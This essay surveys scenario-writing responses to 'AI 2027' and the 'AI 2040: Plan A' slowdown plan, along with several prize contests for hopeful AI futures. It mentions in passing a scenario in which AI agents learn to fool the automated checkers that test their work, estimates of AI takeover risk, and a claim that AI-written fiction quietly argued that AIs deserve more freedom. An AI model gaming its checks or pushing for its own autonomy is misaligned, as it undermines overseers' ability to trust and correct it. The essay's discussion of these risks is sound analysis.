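The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, was writing scenarios at the same time as the *AI 2027* team. It published no open call and did not write them in reply to anyone. According to CFG, its staff worked from August 2024 to April 2025, starting with 25 parameters and revising their drafts after structured feedback from outside experts. They also talked informally with the *AI 2027* team.

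CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* contains five scenarios with two endings each. They differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how many organisations control it. In "The Plateau", models in 2026 still make basic reasoning errors, a shortage of data slows progress, and AI agents learn to fool the automated checkers that test their work. American investment stalls, while Europe benefits from small, cheap models that run locally and suit local languages. By 2029 this leads either to "A Bright Winter", where AI is widely shared and trusted, or to "Decentralised Mayhem", with cyberattacks and a public backlash.

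None of the *AI 2027* replies discussed above gives Europe a leading part. Yitz's story has one joke about the European Union, which announces that it will release a competitive AI "any year now". CFG also had a slow-progress scenario because speed was one of its two axes, whereas several people answering *AI 2027* took its speed for granted.

The crux test can't be applied properly to CFG's work, since there was no opposing author to reply. The speed of progress would fail the test anyway, because the *AI 2027* team had published a whole forecast about it. CFG did better at widening the range of futures. Its one organised team wrote ten endings, which cover more ground than most of the individual replies to *AI 2027* combined, and it could include the dull ending without waiting for a volunteer to choose it.

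### What events have tested

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their predictions for 2025 against what had happened. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the story, so that 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives an overall pace of about 65%. Some of the results were:

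| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The coding score had been 72% when the scenario came out, so it rose by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. The team got the 65% figure by averaging the results by category, so that computing power, the subject of 7 of the 15 predictions, wouldn't dominate. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

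The scenario's takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, runs from about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from roughly 32 to 49 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The team pushed this estimate back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

That estimate soon looked too slow. By August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70–90%, and on 10 November the AI Futures Project published another update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

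This weakens the replies built on delay. In Yitz's story, investors abandon AI in 2025, but OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion that year. There has been no second Great Depression, and China had not invaded Taiwan by early December 2026. These misses don't count much against Yitz, who never called his story likely, and any of his three shocks could still happen. CFG's plateau scenario has fared worse because it depends on AI stalling by 2026. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that *AI 2027* had predicted the "quick takeover of coding agents in early 2026", though he helped write that scenario and so has an interest in its reputation.

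So far, Harms has been right that several companies would race closely. A reader of the grading argued that even the corrected lead of 0–2 months was too definite, because different companies were ahead at different things and the team hadn't said which one it thought was leading. But the team's main argument was that a small lead would become a large one during an intelligence explosion, and evidence from 2025 can't test that.

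Alexander also credited *AI 2027* with predicting "something like the fight over Fable", one of Anthropic's models. He was presumably referring to a dispute in June 2026 in which the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again 19 days later. Lawfare described the dispute that October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The government intervened, as the *AI 2027* team expected, but the episode also supports Harms's doubts about how predictable government policy would be.

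The first dates in Ånestrand's scenario have passed without any sign of 100,000 rogue AIs. It is too early to count this against the scenario, because he took its speed of progress from *AI 2027*. His first wave comes about 15 months after *AI 2027* was published, and at 65% of that pace it would come in about March 2027.

The evidence on whether companies release their best models has changed direction. The policy writer Anton Leicht had sided with Harms, arguing that companies would have to sell impressive products to keep raising the money they needed. The *AI 2027* team replied that the intelligence explosion would take only about a year, and that private demonstrations would satisfy investors for that long. It pointed to Safe Superintelligence, which was worth $30 billion and had never made a product.

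In early 2026, the evidence seemed to support Harms and Leicht. A reader of the team's grading had expected OpenBrain to withhold Agent-1 for at least four months, but estimated that customers were getting the best coding agents after about one month. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 less than two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which left little time for a secret lead.

By the end of the year, this was no longer true. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the strongest of these could be released safely, and some were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain holds back its best models mainly because they are more useful for its own research, so the team was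 closer on what the companies would do than on why. The scenario depends on companies holding back models only during the intelligence explosion, and Harms's prediction about very advanced models also concerned that period, so 2027 will be a better test of both.

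## Prizes for hopeful or uneventful AI futures, 2025 to 2026

Most stories written in reply to *AI 2027* kept its central event, the arrival of an AI that can outwit everybody, and changed the date or the politics around it. Other organisers meanwhile asked for scenarios in which no such AI arrives, or in which AI turns out well. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology, wrote two such scenarios, paid people to comment on them, and later held a contest for more. A contest called GPU World offered $100,000 for accounts of a world where AI stops improving but everybody gets access to it. The Protopian Prize paid for fiction about AI and institutions under public control.

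### Two futures without a race to AGI

Foresight's AI Pathways project came out in August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning positive futures with technology*. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote its two scenarios, which run to 2035, after interviewing experts and taking several rounds of comments. The project credits 26 contributors, 13 for each scenario.

The first future in Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* explores whether "Tool AI", which is advanced but often narrow, could deliver many of the benefits that people expect from AGI. A tool in this sense does a particular job when somebody asks and leaves the decisions to that person, whereas an agent gets a goal and works out what to do next. For example, a tool might predict which of a thousand molecules will stick to a protein, and a chemist would choose one to test. An agent might choose the molecule,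 order the ingredients and book the laboratory.

Vassar's team had a similar idea in *Hall of Mirrors*, where narrow AI is so good that hardly anyone asks for AGI. High computing costs largely explain the outcome in that story. In the Foresight scenario, people choose tools over agents, so the main difficulty is political. A company that sells only tools will lose customers if its rivals' agents save more labour, and a government may likewise fear falling behind. Foresight evidently knew about this problem, because it asked Anthony Aguirre on a podcast to stress-test the scenario's incentives, its legal liability and whether anyone could plausibly make it happen.

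The second future is called "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for decentralised, democratic, defensive and differential. Differential acceleration means speeding up some technologies more than others, in this case the ones that protect people. Better vaccines and more secure software, for example, make attacks harder without giving their owners much power to attack others. In the scenario, progress comes from many groups that coordinate from the bottom up, using privacy-preserving infrastructure and systems designed to survive failures.

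The d/acc scenario differs sharply from *AI 2027* on who makes the decisions, since in *AI 2027* a single committee votes on the fate of humanity. Kokotajlo had challenged Vitalik Buterin, whose objections relied on defensive technology, to write his own version of events. The d/acc scenario partly meets that challenge because Buterin contributed to it, but two other people wrote it, and Foresight warns against reading it as any contributor's official position.

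The Tool AI and d/acc futures look hard to combine. A Tool AI world needs someone to stop people building agents, most obviously a strong central authority. People in the d/acc world distrust central authorities and spread capable technology widely, which makes such a ban harder to enforce. Someone writing a rival to either scenario could start with this conflict. A Future of Life Institute podcast presented both futures as alternatives to a default race towards AGI, and in it Erkers discussed how they might fit together.

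When the Foresight Institute announced the project on LessWrong, it offered the two scenarios as "concrete starting points for critique" and said they were neither predictions nor endorsements. Each is meant to be plausible under certain conditions, so arguing that those conditions won't hold does not refute it. This protects the scenarios from a lot of criticism, perhaps too much.

### A prize for comments

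Foresight then turned important milestones from each scenario into questions on the forecasting site Metaculus and offered $5,000 to be shared by the eight people who wrote the best comments on them. None of the earlier organisers had tried this. The competition ended in November 2025, but anyone can still make forecasts on the questions until 2030.

The questions let forecasters put probabilities on a story's events, which is hard to do in the story itself. If they give one milestone a 60% chance and the next a 5% chance, readers can see where most forecasters stop believing the story, and may learn why from the comments. Paying for comments also let Foresight hand out the money within months, rather than waiting until as late as 2030 to find out whose forecasts were best.

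The average prize was $625, two and a half times the minimum that the AI Futures Project offered for changing its mind on an important forecast. A comment also takes much less work than a rival scenario. A critic could win by explaining why a milestone would never happen, which made the comment prize more like the two worldview contests than the 2022 worldbuilding contest, where entrants had to create an entire world.

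Forecasts of this kind are hard to interpret because the scenarios depend on people's choices. For example, forecasters might give a 10% chance that before 2030 a large country will make developers pay for all harm done by autonomous agents. That could mean the law would be unworkable, or that it would work well but governments are unlikely to pass it. Only the first would be a good objection to the Tool AI scenario. Forecasters could separate the two by answering a conditional question, such as whether sales of agents would fall if the law passed. The questions also close five years before the scenarios end, so they can test only the first half of either future.

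### A course before the contest

Foresight Institute's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* describes the $10,000 AI Futures Challenge, a 2026 contest that asked entrants to imagine a future where AI has gone right. Anyone aged 16 or over could enter by 30 June, alone or in a team. The best world overall would win $5,000, and five prizes of $1,000 would go to the best visuals, transformative technology, institution and transformed sector, and to the most inspiring vision. Foresight said it would announce the winners in mid-July.

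Its staff judged entries on imagination, coherence, hopefulness, and ambition that a reader could trace back to the present. They wanted worlds that were "meaningfully good without feeling naive". The last criterion partly addresses the worry Kokotajlo had raised in 2022, that writers would reach a happy ending by quietly assuming good luck, but a writer can describe every step of a path and still depend on luck at each one.

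Every entrant first had to complete a free online course of about an hour and a half. This probably made the contest less intimidating for people who had never written a scenario, and much less demanding than the 2022 contest, which required a 23-year timeline and artwork. It also meant that all the outsiders received the same instruction before they started. The course page lists twelve guest lecturers, four of whom (Aguirre, Anton Korinek, Christine Peterson and Glen Weyl) had contributed to AI Pathways.

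The worlds in the course's public gallery suggest that the two futures Foresight had already published influenced some participants. The first page shows eight worlds, one of which is a test of the submission form. Four of the other seven each echo one of Foresight's futures. "Promptopia 2035" relies mainly on Tool AI and uses that term. "The Open Horizon Network" describes a shift away from centralised digital monopolies. In "The Dawn of the Living Council", open-source AI has replaced failed centralised corporate networks. "The Golden Future World" has decentralised clean energy.

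Seven worlds is a small sample from a ten-page gallery, and some of them may not have been contest entries. Decentralisation is also popular among people who have never heard of Foresight. Still, a compulsory course makes outsiders less likely to question the organisers' assumptions.

### A future where AI stops in September 2026

GPU World's *What if the world had one GPU per person?* required entrants to assume that the best AI stops improving on 1 September 2026. After that, it gets faster and cheaper but never becomes superhuman. By 2040, the world has the equivalent of 8 billion of today's leading GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models. Everybody can then use a model as good as Fable or Sol, the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models of 2026, at any hour. The organisers call this future "mundane".

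Disagreement about the speed of progress had spoiled many of the arguments and bets about *AI 2027*. The premise of GPU World avoids this problem by fixing the speed for every entrant. If one entrant expects AI tutors to transform village schools and another expects pupils to use them to avoid learning anything, both are assuming the same model at the same price, so their disagreement must be about schools and pupils.

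GPU World fixes how capable AI is and varies how many people have it, so that the effect of that change is visible. The seven ground rules of the 2022 worldbuilding contest did something similar, but they also fixed the balance of power and ruled out major wars. GPU World leaves politics open. Its organisers ask whether the result will be a surveillance state and what will happen to social media, medicine and poor countries, the last of which they think most writers ignore.

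The isolation isn't perfect, because GPU World gives no reason why progress stops. If governments had banned further development, somebody would still be inspecting data centres in 2040, whereas if researchers had run out of ideas, there would be no inspectors and investors would probably have faced years of disappointment. Two entrants might disagree about 2040 because they assumed different causes without stating them.

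Quantity can also partly substitute for capability. A thousand copies of a model working for a year can do things that one copy can't do in an hour. If the world had 8 million suitable GPUs in 2026 (an invented figure, but a reasonable one, since factories make only a few million a year), reaching 8 billion by 2040 would require a thousandfold increase, or about 64% growth every year. An economy with a thousand times as much machine thinking might not feel very mundane.

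The scenario could also need a lot of electricity. Nvidia's B300, one of the chips in the premise, uses up to 1,400 watts, so 8 billion of them would draw about 11 terawatts at full power, roughly three times the world's current electricity use. The organisers ask only for equivalent performance, which better chips and software could supply with far less power. A hundredfold reduction would bring the total down to about 3% of today's electricity use, but the entrant would then be describing a world where hardware improves enormously without a similar improvement in AI.

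GPU World's premise also assumes that everyone has access, so it leaves open whether AI would spread that widely on its own. Five companies could easily own eight billion GPUs. Under this premise, a sceptic who thinks new technology always stays unevenly distributed has to argue about what people get to do with their access.

The pause that GPU World's entrants had to imagine was a premise rather than a forecast, and it did not happen. Anthropic released a better version of Fable on 9 November, nine days after entries closed, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported that the new version's record benchmark score had beaten the earlier trend. The questions about schools, surveillance and poor countries are still worth answering, since many of them will come up even if AI keeps improving.

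### Who gets the $100,000

First prize is $40,000, 16 times what the AI Futures Project offered for a full rival scenario. Second prize is $20,000, third is $12,000, and seven finalists get $4,000 each. Entries could be fiction or nonfiction, and stories could be up to 5,000 words long.

The judges are the novelist Neal Stephenson, the essayist Gwern Branwen, and Matt Huang of the investment firm Paradigm, which supports the contest. They will read only the ten best entries from a first round of screening. Because there are ten prizes, the screening determines who wins money, and the judges only set the amounts. This is a sensible use of Stephenson's time, but it gives great influence to a stage that entrants know little about. Critics of the Future Fund made a similar complaint in 2022, when the fund said it would not read everything.

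GPU World expects to announce its winners in December 2026 and will publish the top three.

### Stories about AI that the public controls

Metagov, which calls itself a laboratory for digital self-governance, and the Public AI Network held the Protopian Prize contest from 1 May to 31 July 2026. The word "protopian" comes from the writer Kevin Kelly. In the contest, it means a future that becomes "workably better than today" through steady small improvements and is neither flawless nor catastrophic.

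Protopian Prize's *Write the story of humanity's future* describes the contest's two categories. The Public AI category asked for stories about AI built for public benefit. Writers could address ethical training, long-term maintenance, fair treatment of artists, or ownership by a community instead of a company. The Democratic Futures category was about institutions that give people more control over their society, for example through better decision-making or public services, or new ways to fight disinformation and surveillance. AI did not have to play a leading part in these stories.

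The winner of each category would receive $5,000, according to Schroeder's *Forget Saving the World. Tell Us What 'Better' Looks Like*. Schroeder was one of the judges, along with the novelists Ruthanna Emrys, Annalee Newitz, Deji Bryce Olukotun and Hannu Rajaniemi. Stories had to be unpublished and between 500 and 6,000 words. Entrants did not have to supply a timeline or answer questions about how AI stayed safe.

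In November, Metagov published the Democratic Futures runner-up, *Heal the Game* (Rosenbaum, 2026). The story is set in a former factory town in America around 2130. Free high-speed trains connect the town to everywhere else. Old solar panels in the hills produce more electricity than it can use, and a fifty-storey vertical farm, a gift from the nearest big city, feeds everybody. The narrator explains that food and power are free in this age so that people can belong to a larger society without being forced to.

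Someone in the town has nevertheless committed a murder. Two outsiders arrive to investigate, and one of them, a "societal analyst", asks for all the data the town has ever kept. The local policeman objects, citing privacy and local autonomy, and the analyst is shocked that he carries a weapon. In this world of easy plenty, the difficult question is how much a self-governing town must reveal to the society that supports it.

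That is a real disagreement about democracy, and the story opens with the possibility that its era's answer to everything has failed in this town. As a scenario, though, it leaves out how the world reached this future, which takes up most of *AI 2027*. The opening is set more than a hundred years after 2026, when free energy and food are long established, and those first scenes contain no argument to persuade a reader who doubts that politics could get there. A short story doesn't need one, but the omission makes Rosenbaum's entry hard to test against someone else's forecast.

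The organisers planned a winners' event with readings that would address how the world gets from 2026 to each imagined future, according to Protopian Prize's *Online Winners Showcase*. Judges would also talk with the writers about their stories. A little over 200 people signed up. The 2022 worldbuilding contest had no stage at which entrants argued with one another, and a public conversation between writers and judges is a partial step towards one.

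### When an entry can disagree with its sponsor

Since its worldbuilding contest, the Future of Life Institute has run two creative contests of another kind, both meant to spread a message it already had. *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) was for creative work that would teach people about superintelligence and its risks. *Keep The Future Human* (2025) was for work that would bring the ideas in Aguirre's essay of the same name to a wider audience. Aguirre argues that people should not build superhuman general AI, at least for now, and should instead build powerful tools that they can control.

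This is reasonable to fund, but it produces very different entries from a call for rival futures. The best entry is the one that makes Aguirre's case most vividly, so an artist who thinks he is wrong gains nothing by explaining why. The contest can produce new ways to present an argument but is badly suited to finding flaws in it.

The difference is easiest to see by imagining two stories and submitting both to every contest. In one, AI stays at about its present level, becomes very cheap, and makes life worse because employers and governments use it to watch everybody. In the other, superintelligence arrives in 2030 and life becomes wonderful. Going by the published aims and criteria, they would probably fare like this:

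| Contest | Cheap, ordinary AI makes life worse | Superintelligence makes life wonderful |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Challenge | Loses marks for hopefulness | Could win, if the path from today is believable |
| GPU World | Could win | Breaks the premise |
| Protopian Prize | Could win only if people start to put things right | Too sudden and too perfect |
| *Superintelligence Imagined* | Off the subject | Works against the message |
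| *Keep The Future Human* | Undermines the case for tools | Works against the message |

GPU World is the only one of these prizes that specifies the technology but not how much it changes the world. Its organisers expect AI to matter, and think that even today's models could change more than the smartphone did, but an entry in which hardly anything has changed by 2040 could still win $40,000. Foresight requires a future in which life is good but lets entrants choose the technology. An entry could therefore contradict both AI Pathways scenarios by putting one benevolent AGI in charge of everything, as the Cambridge team's *Core Central* did in 2022.

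The Protopian Prize fixes both the verdict and part of the method. Schroeder asked people not to pander to the judges' ideas, and there is no reason to doubt that he meant it, but the judges' tastes were not the only constraint. A Public AI story had to be about AI built for public benefit, and one of the hosts exists to promote public AI. A writer could invent an unusual form of collective ownership and show it going through a terrible crisis, but one who believed that private companies would do the job better had little reason to enter.

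Organizers who want disagreement have to reward it in the judging. In 2023, Open Philanthropy based two-thirds of an essay's score on whether it changed the judges' beliefs, and all six winners challenged Open Philanthropy's worries. None of the contests for hopeful or uneventful futures has a comparable criterion. Foresight's comment prize came closest, because a good comment on a forecasting question can be a reason why the scenario won't happen.

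### Entries written with language models

By 2026 a language model could write a hopeful scenario in a minute, so the organisers had to decide whether to accept entries written with one. Foresight's rules allowed AI tools. GPU World also allowed them but advised against using them, warning that language models tend to make writing worse and less original, and that these flaws are especially obvious to someone reading many such entries together. It asked entrants to disclose any use.

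Similarity between entries matters in a contest whose purpose is variety. A writer who gets a plot from a model may end up with a better story than they could have written alone. But if a hundred writers ask the same model, the judges may receive the same few plots, in which case the organiser learns very little.

The 2026 Unslop contest was for fiction written entirely by AI. Branwen read the stories and thought a large fraction were hidden allegories about chatbots, usually about how powerless AIs are and why people should give them more freedom. One of his examples, "The Tallyman", is about a debt-collecting creature that can't break its own rules even when it seems to feel regret. He added that most judges had not noticed the allegories when they read the semifinalists. His comments appear in *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, a Hacker News discussion started by networked.

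If he is right, the stories were less varied than they looked. The bias would be particularly awkward in a contest about the future of AI, because entries might lean towards giving AIs more power without the entrants intending to argue for it.

Several people in the discussion doubted Branwen's claim. One read "The Tallyman", found no such message, and suggested that Senator McCarthy would have found communism in half of the same stories. Another agreed that the creature stood for AI but could not find the moral. Someone else said that humans also talk about AI nearly all the time now. The claim needs a comparison with human writing. Researchers could test it fairly by mixing human and AI stories, hiding which were which, and asking readers who had not heard his theory to describe what each one was about.

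The contest's conditions also make it a poor guide to ordinary entries. A participant in the discussion pointed out that each story had to come from a single prompt, with no editing afterwards. Someone using a model for GPU World could reject its first ten ideas and rewrite the eleventh. Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* gave a first impression that the results were not slop but not especially good either. ChatGPT rated them very highly, which should probably worry any organiser considering a model for first-round screening.

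Results from Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award, a prize for very short fiction that allows AI, are more favourable to AI-assisted writing. Yu reports in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that in 2026 the organisers counted 491 of 2,107 entries, or about 23%, as partly made by AI. Three of the four winners in the general division had used it. If using AI made no difference to anyone's chances, the probability of at least three of the four winners having used it would be about 4%.

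That apparent advantage is hard to interpret because "used AI" covers a wide range of uses. The grand prize went to a story whose author apparently used AI only to name a fictional disease. Another winner started from ChatGPT's material, then fixed its logic and changed the title and ending. Winners may also have been questioned more closely about their methods than other entrants, which would make AI use look more common among them. Three winners also can't show whether the other 488 AI-assisted entries resembled each other.

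An earlier Hoshi winner, Kamome Ashizawa, used AI to produce 101 stories in three weeks for the 2022 award. Ashizawa wrote most of the winning story, but the other hundred were mostly machine-written. GPU World allows one entry per person.

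## The 2026 invitation to write competing plans in scenario form

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a hopeful scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and the next day it invited other people to write competing ones. Unlike *AI 2027*, which was a prediction, *Plan A* is a recommendation. The launch post, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), called it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the story, governments delay superintelligence until 2040; it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

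The team had tried and failed to write a realistic long pause for *AI 2027*. Plan A is in effect a second attempt, and an easier one, because this time they didn't have to believe governments would agree to it.

### What a rival has to beat

According to its website, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a plan that its authors don't expect governments to adopt, and predicts what would happen if they did. According to Astral Codex Ten, America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart America when doing so benefits them.

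In 2029 the American president proposes a joint slowdown. China accepts because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie, and because it worries about lost jobs and rogue AI. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the owners of big data centres, and the factories that supply them, declare their large purchases and sales of chips. Each country sends inspectors to the other, and by the end of the year each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. In the meantime, all training of new models stops, but existing models keep running in data centres fitted with devices that would reveal any training.

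Development restarts in 2030 under four principles, which an interview summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, sets out clearly:

- Regulators forbid a rapid intelligence explosion, to buy time.
- Companies publish nearly all their AI research, including training methods, but what customers do with AI stays private.
- Many companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability, so no single project builds an overwhelming lead.
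- Progress stays reversible, so that if the deal breaks down, someone can destroy the computing power built under it.

AI matches the best human experts in 2035, and regulators then hold it at that level while those AIs work on alignment under heavy guard. The American economy is booming by then, and a "citizen's dividend" funded by fees on chips and robots rises from $45,000 per adult in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035. In 2040, people give AIs so much control that humans could no longer shut them all down, and a careful, gradual move to superintelligence begins.

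### Larsen's invitation

Thomas Larsen, who started the project and had the final say on its content, published the invitation on 10 July in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a post of suggestions for further work. He wanted "a large set of competing concrete scenarios", both predictive and prescriptive. He wrote that most other proposals are abstract enough to fit many possible futures, which makes their drawbacks hard to see, and that a plan nobody has played out is more likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions.

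Plan A contains a good example of what he means. It calls for companies to publish their research, but nobody can recall an algorithm once it has spread. So regulators in the story prefer progress that comes from adding chips, because someone can always switch off a data centre. That creates an enormous stock of chips, which a country could use to race ahead if it broke the deal. To prevent this, each power builds its new data centres in a country where its rival could easily attack them. China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the Americans and Canadians would try to seize China's data centres, but China would destroy the centres first.

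Kyle Corbitt, one of the critics in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), couldn't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if the pitch was that Canada is a soft target. A one-page list of principles would not have included the detail about Canada, so readers could not have seen this problem.

Larsen named four plans that might compete with his own:

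- **An indefinite halt**, which the team calls Plan S. Progress at the frontier stops for at least a few years, and versions differ on what would allow it to resume, such as better alignment research or more intelligent humans.
- **A domestic-first Plan A.** The United States slows its own companies for a long time, and seeks a treaty later if other countries don't do the same.
- **Arms control for GPUs.** Countries agree to limit how many AI chips they own or make.
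- **A "CERN for AI"**, after the European physics laboratory. One international project builds the most advanced AI, and everybody else has to stay well behind it.

He also wanted variants of Plan A that change any of its assumptions, and plans that would be worse than Plan A but easier to carry out.

Larsen offered no money for any of this. The team was "considering" fairly large prizes for follow-up research of all kinds, but he gave no amount, deadline or judge. Hamamoto's list of what the team did between July and early October includes no prize.

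### Rival forecasts and rival plans

A rival to *AI 2027* predicts a different course of events, and in a few years everyone can see which scenario was closer. But a rival to Plan A might share all of its predictions and still recommend something else. That disagreement will be harder to settle, because governments can try only one course from any given starting point and nobody will see how the others would have turned out.

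A rival plan can also deserve support despite being worse than Plan A, if governments are much more likely to adopt it. Eli Lifland's comparison of the plans, which Hamamoto reports, helps show when that is the case. The middle two columns are Lifland's median estimates, assuming the United States attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column is the range of estimates from five of the authors.

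| Plan | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D.

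Suppose a failed campaign always leaves the world with Plan D. Moving from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 47 points, to 72%, while moving to C+ raises it by 20 points, to 45%. C+ is therefore the better cause if the same effort raises its chances by more than about 2.4 times as much as it would raise Plan A's. Writers can use a scenario to test whether the 72% and 45% are believable, but a scenario is much less useful for predicting how many senators will change their minds.

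Alexander (2026) takes up this argument in an essay, *Against SURA*. He groups the plans into a global pause and a version of Plan C, in which safety-minded companies use whatever lead they have to work on alignment just before superintelligence. He prefers the pause, but complains that campaigners now make Plan C less likely to be done well while barely raising the chance of a pause, if at all. Readers can take either side without disputing anything in *AI 2040*.

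The authors disagree about facts too. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of an AI takeover in the Plan C story at roughly 70%, while Ryan Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. Greenblatt's figure would make Plan C about as safe from takeover as the most optimistic author thinks Plan A is. His case for Plan A over Plan C presumably rests largely on other dangers, such as a few people ending up with all the power. He would therefore be sympathetic to a scenario in which Plan C goes well.

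### Plan A or no chip factories

Lifland's table leaves out Plan S, although the authors are sympathetic to it and think it might be better than Plan A. They recommend Plan A mainly because they expect a halt to collapse within a decade or so, with less alignment research done by then. They say the choice depends on how long a deal between America and China would last and how hard alignment is. By the test used for the replies to *AI 2027*, a rival scenario that relies on a durable deal would therefore have to show what makes the deal last, because merely assuming it would expose no new crux.

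One of Plan A's readers suggested that governments could do that by destroying many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines inside, then dispersing the engineers. If the deal later collapsed, everyone would have to rebuild the industry before they could race.

The team's own estimates give this some support. Larsen's best guess is that cutting research computing power to a tenth would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. Under Plan D, the team expects about a year between automated coding and an AI capable of taking over. With a tenth of the chips, it would take about six years, roughly as long as under Plan A.

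In Plan A, by contrast, the stock of chips keeps growing. Hamamoto gives 2,800 H100-equivalents (each matching one of Nvidia's H100 chips) as 0.001% of the world's computing power early in the deal, so the whole stock is about 280 million. By 2034 it is 60 billion, more than 200 times as large. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this "dry tinder", because a country that broke the deal could quickly use all those chips to build superintelligence. Plan A is safe from this only if the data centres in Canada and Mongolia really would be destroyed in that case.

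But destroying the industry makes secret projects more dangerous. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would own one in 600,000 of the world's chips in the Plan A of 2034. If dismantling had left 5% (an invented figure) of the original 280 million chips, the same project would own one in 140. A member of the team raised this problem in reply to the reader, suggesting that by 2040, talks on how to restart AI safely might still be dragging on, while a hidden project had spent ten years improving its algorithms and was close to automating AI research. The team member also said that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, and that it wasn't obvious which would do better in the team's models.

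Even if the models settled the question, two people who accepted the result could choose differently. Astral Codex Ten suggests cancer cures by 2035 under Plan A, so someone with cancer may well want to keep the factories, while someone who mainly fears extinction may not. A person who preferred dismantling them might still campaign for Plan A because they think no government will blow up its most valuable industry. A full scenario would also have to include what Taiwan gets for giving up its chip factories, which a proposal in a comment can leave out.

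### Comments, critiques and one change of order

No full rival scenario seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest are short branches within *AI 2040* that play out Plans B, C, D and S. For the endings of C and D, *AI 2040* refers readers back to *AI 2027*. There is also an unofficial visual novel, but it adapts Plan A rather than competing with it.

Most replies under Larsen's post on the AI Futures Project's blog were objections or suggestions. One reader listed existing proposals for a halt as good candidates to turn into scenarios, including *A Narrow Path* from the campaign group Control AI and several papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Another attacked the estimate that a secret Chinese project would have less than a 10% chance of winning, and so wouldn't be worth starting. This reader argued that China might sign the deal and cheat anyway,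 because slowing America down is a gain even if the secret project fails. A third found government monitoring of all computing at least as frightening as superintelligence, an objection that a better forecast wouldn't answer.

The same thing happened in a September discussion, *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*. One person called handing control to AIs in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent" and wanted Plan S. The reply was that a halt couldn't last for millennia, which may be true but doesn't address the moral objection.

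The better-known critics wrote comments or essays. Nate Soares of MIRI doubted that Plan A would work as written, but thought attempting it might produce the evidence to convince leaders to switch to Plan S. Richard Ngo, who had helped improve drafts, complained that readers couldn't tell which parts were goals and which were there for realism. Larsen pointed him to a supplement that separates them. *Plan A by AI 2040* largely endorses the advice and lists many small doubts. *Total research transparency would be nice* discusses only one of the four principles.

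A few of these comments could have become scenarios. Under the launch post, Csaba Tóth argued that the American government would never leave superintelligence to private companies once it believed in the danger, and that a popular politician would promise to take the companies over. Plan B partly covers this, though Tóth thought it had been left out. The president controls a merged national project in that plan, but the US also sabotages China. A government takeover combined with a Chinese deal would be a real alternative to Plan A's dozens of companies, and a story could test whether it would be any harder to verify. In another discussion, *AI 2040 Plan A*, a comment raised something close to a new crux, which is that AIs might not become good enough at philosophy by default to be trusted with the handover. One of the authors agreed and wished the team had thought about this more carefully.

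The most substantial answer to the invitation came from the team itself. On 5 August it published tentative proposals for domestic regulation and wrote that it might be good to start there and expand to a treaty later, the reverse of the order in *AI 2040*. One option would require companies to use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety work, leaving 5% for everything else. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that leading companies devote about half to AI research, so the option would cut computing power for that research roughly tenfold. On Larsen's estimate, that would slow an American intelligence explosion about sixfold. Lifland's table nevertheless gives C+ only about a year and a half, presumably because China would catch up if America waited longer. A scenario that started with domestic regulation would have to address this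 problem. The August post lists policy options but doesn't develop them into a scenario.

### Why nobody has written one

The obvious reason is the amount of work involved. Six authors spent most of a year on *AI 2040*, which runs to 90 pages with more than a dozen supplements, and Kokotajlo and colleagues ended their launch post by complaining that "these megaprojects take so much time". A lone writer who started on 10 July and aimed for the same standard would have years to go. But Yitz answered *AI 2027* within days, so the workload can't be the whole explanation. A short rival to Plan A was possible, and Larsen would probably have welcomed one.

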